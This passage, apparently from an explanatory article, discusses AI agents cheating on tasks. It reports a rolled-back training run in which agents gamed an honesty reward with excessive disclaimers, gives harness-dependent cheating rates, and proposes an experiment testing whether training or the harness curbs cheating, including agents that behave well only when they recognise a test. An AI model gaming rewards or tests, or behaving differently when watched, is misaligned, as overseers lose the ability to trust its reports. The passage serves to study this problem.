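Training against cheating also needs a signal, which the model can game too. Phan and colleagues cite a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Cheating fell between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These falls are the best evidence that developers can make progress anyway, though neither comparison isolates the change in training that caused the fall.

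### Better checks or better-trained agents?

Current results don't settle whether the model or the harness (the software around it) affects cheating more, because the two usually change together. However, Phan and colleagues ran six models in two harnesses each. Moving Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one raised its average cheating rate from 42% to 97%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 52% to 49%. For some models, the cheating rate seems to depend heavily on the harness.

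A direct test would train two agents from the same base model, one with ordinary rewards and one without the rewards that encourage hacking. Each agent would work in two harnesses, a weak one with visible tests and open shortcuts, and a strong one with hidden tests and the known shortcuts closed. Some tasks would be impossible. Others would include obstacles, either faults the agent is allowed to fix or instructions to stop. People would review the finished work, and the researchers would separately count real successes, false passes and honest reports of failure.

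The most informative tasks would contain shortcuts that neither the training nor the strong harness was designed to prevent. If the specially trained agent avoids these shortcuts even in the weak harness, training matters more than the harness. If both agents use them whenever they can, developers will have to keep finding and closing shortcuts. The researchers should also run each task with and without telling the agent that it measures behaviour, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make the training look more effective than it is.
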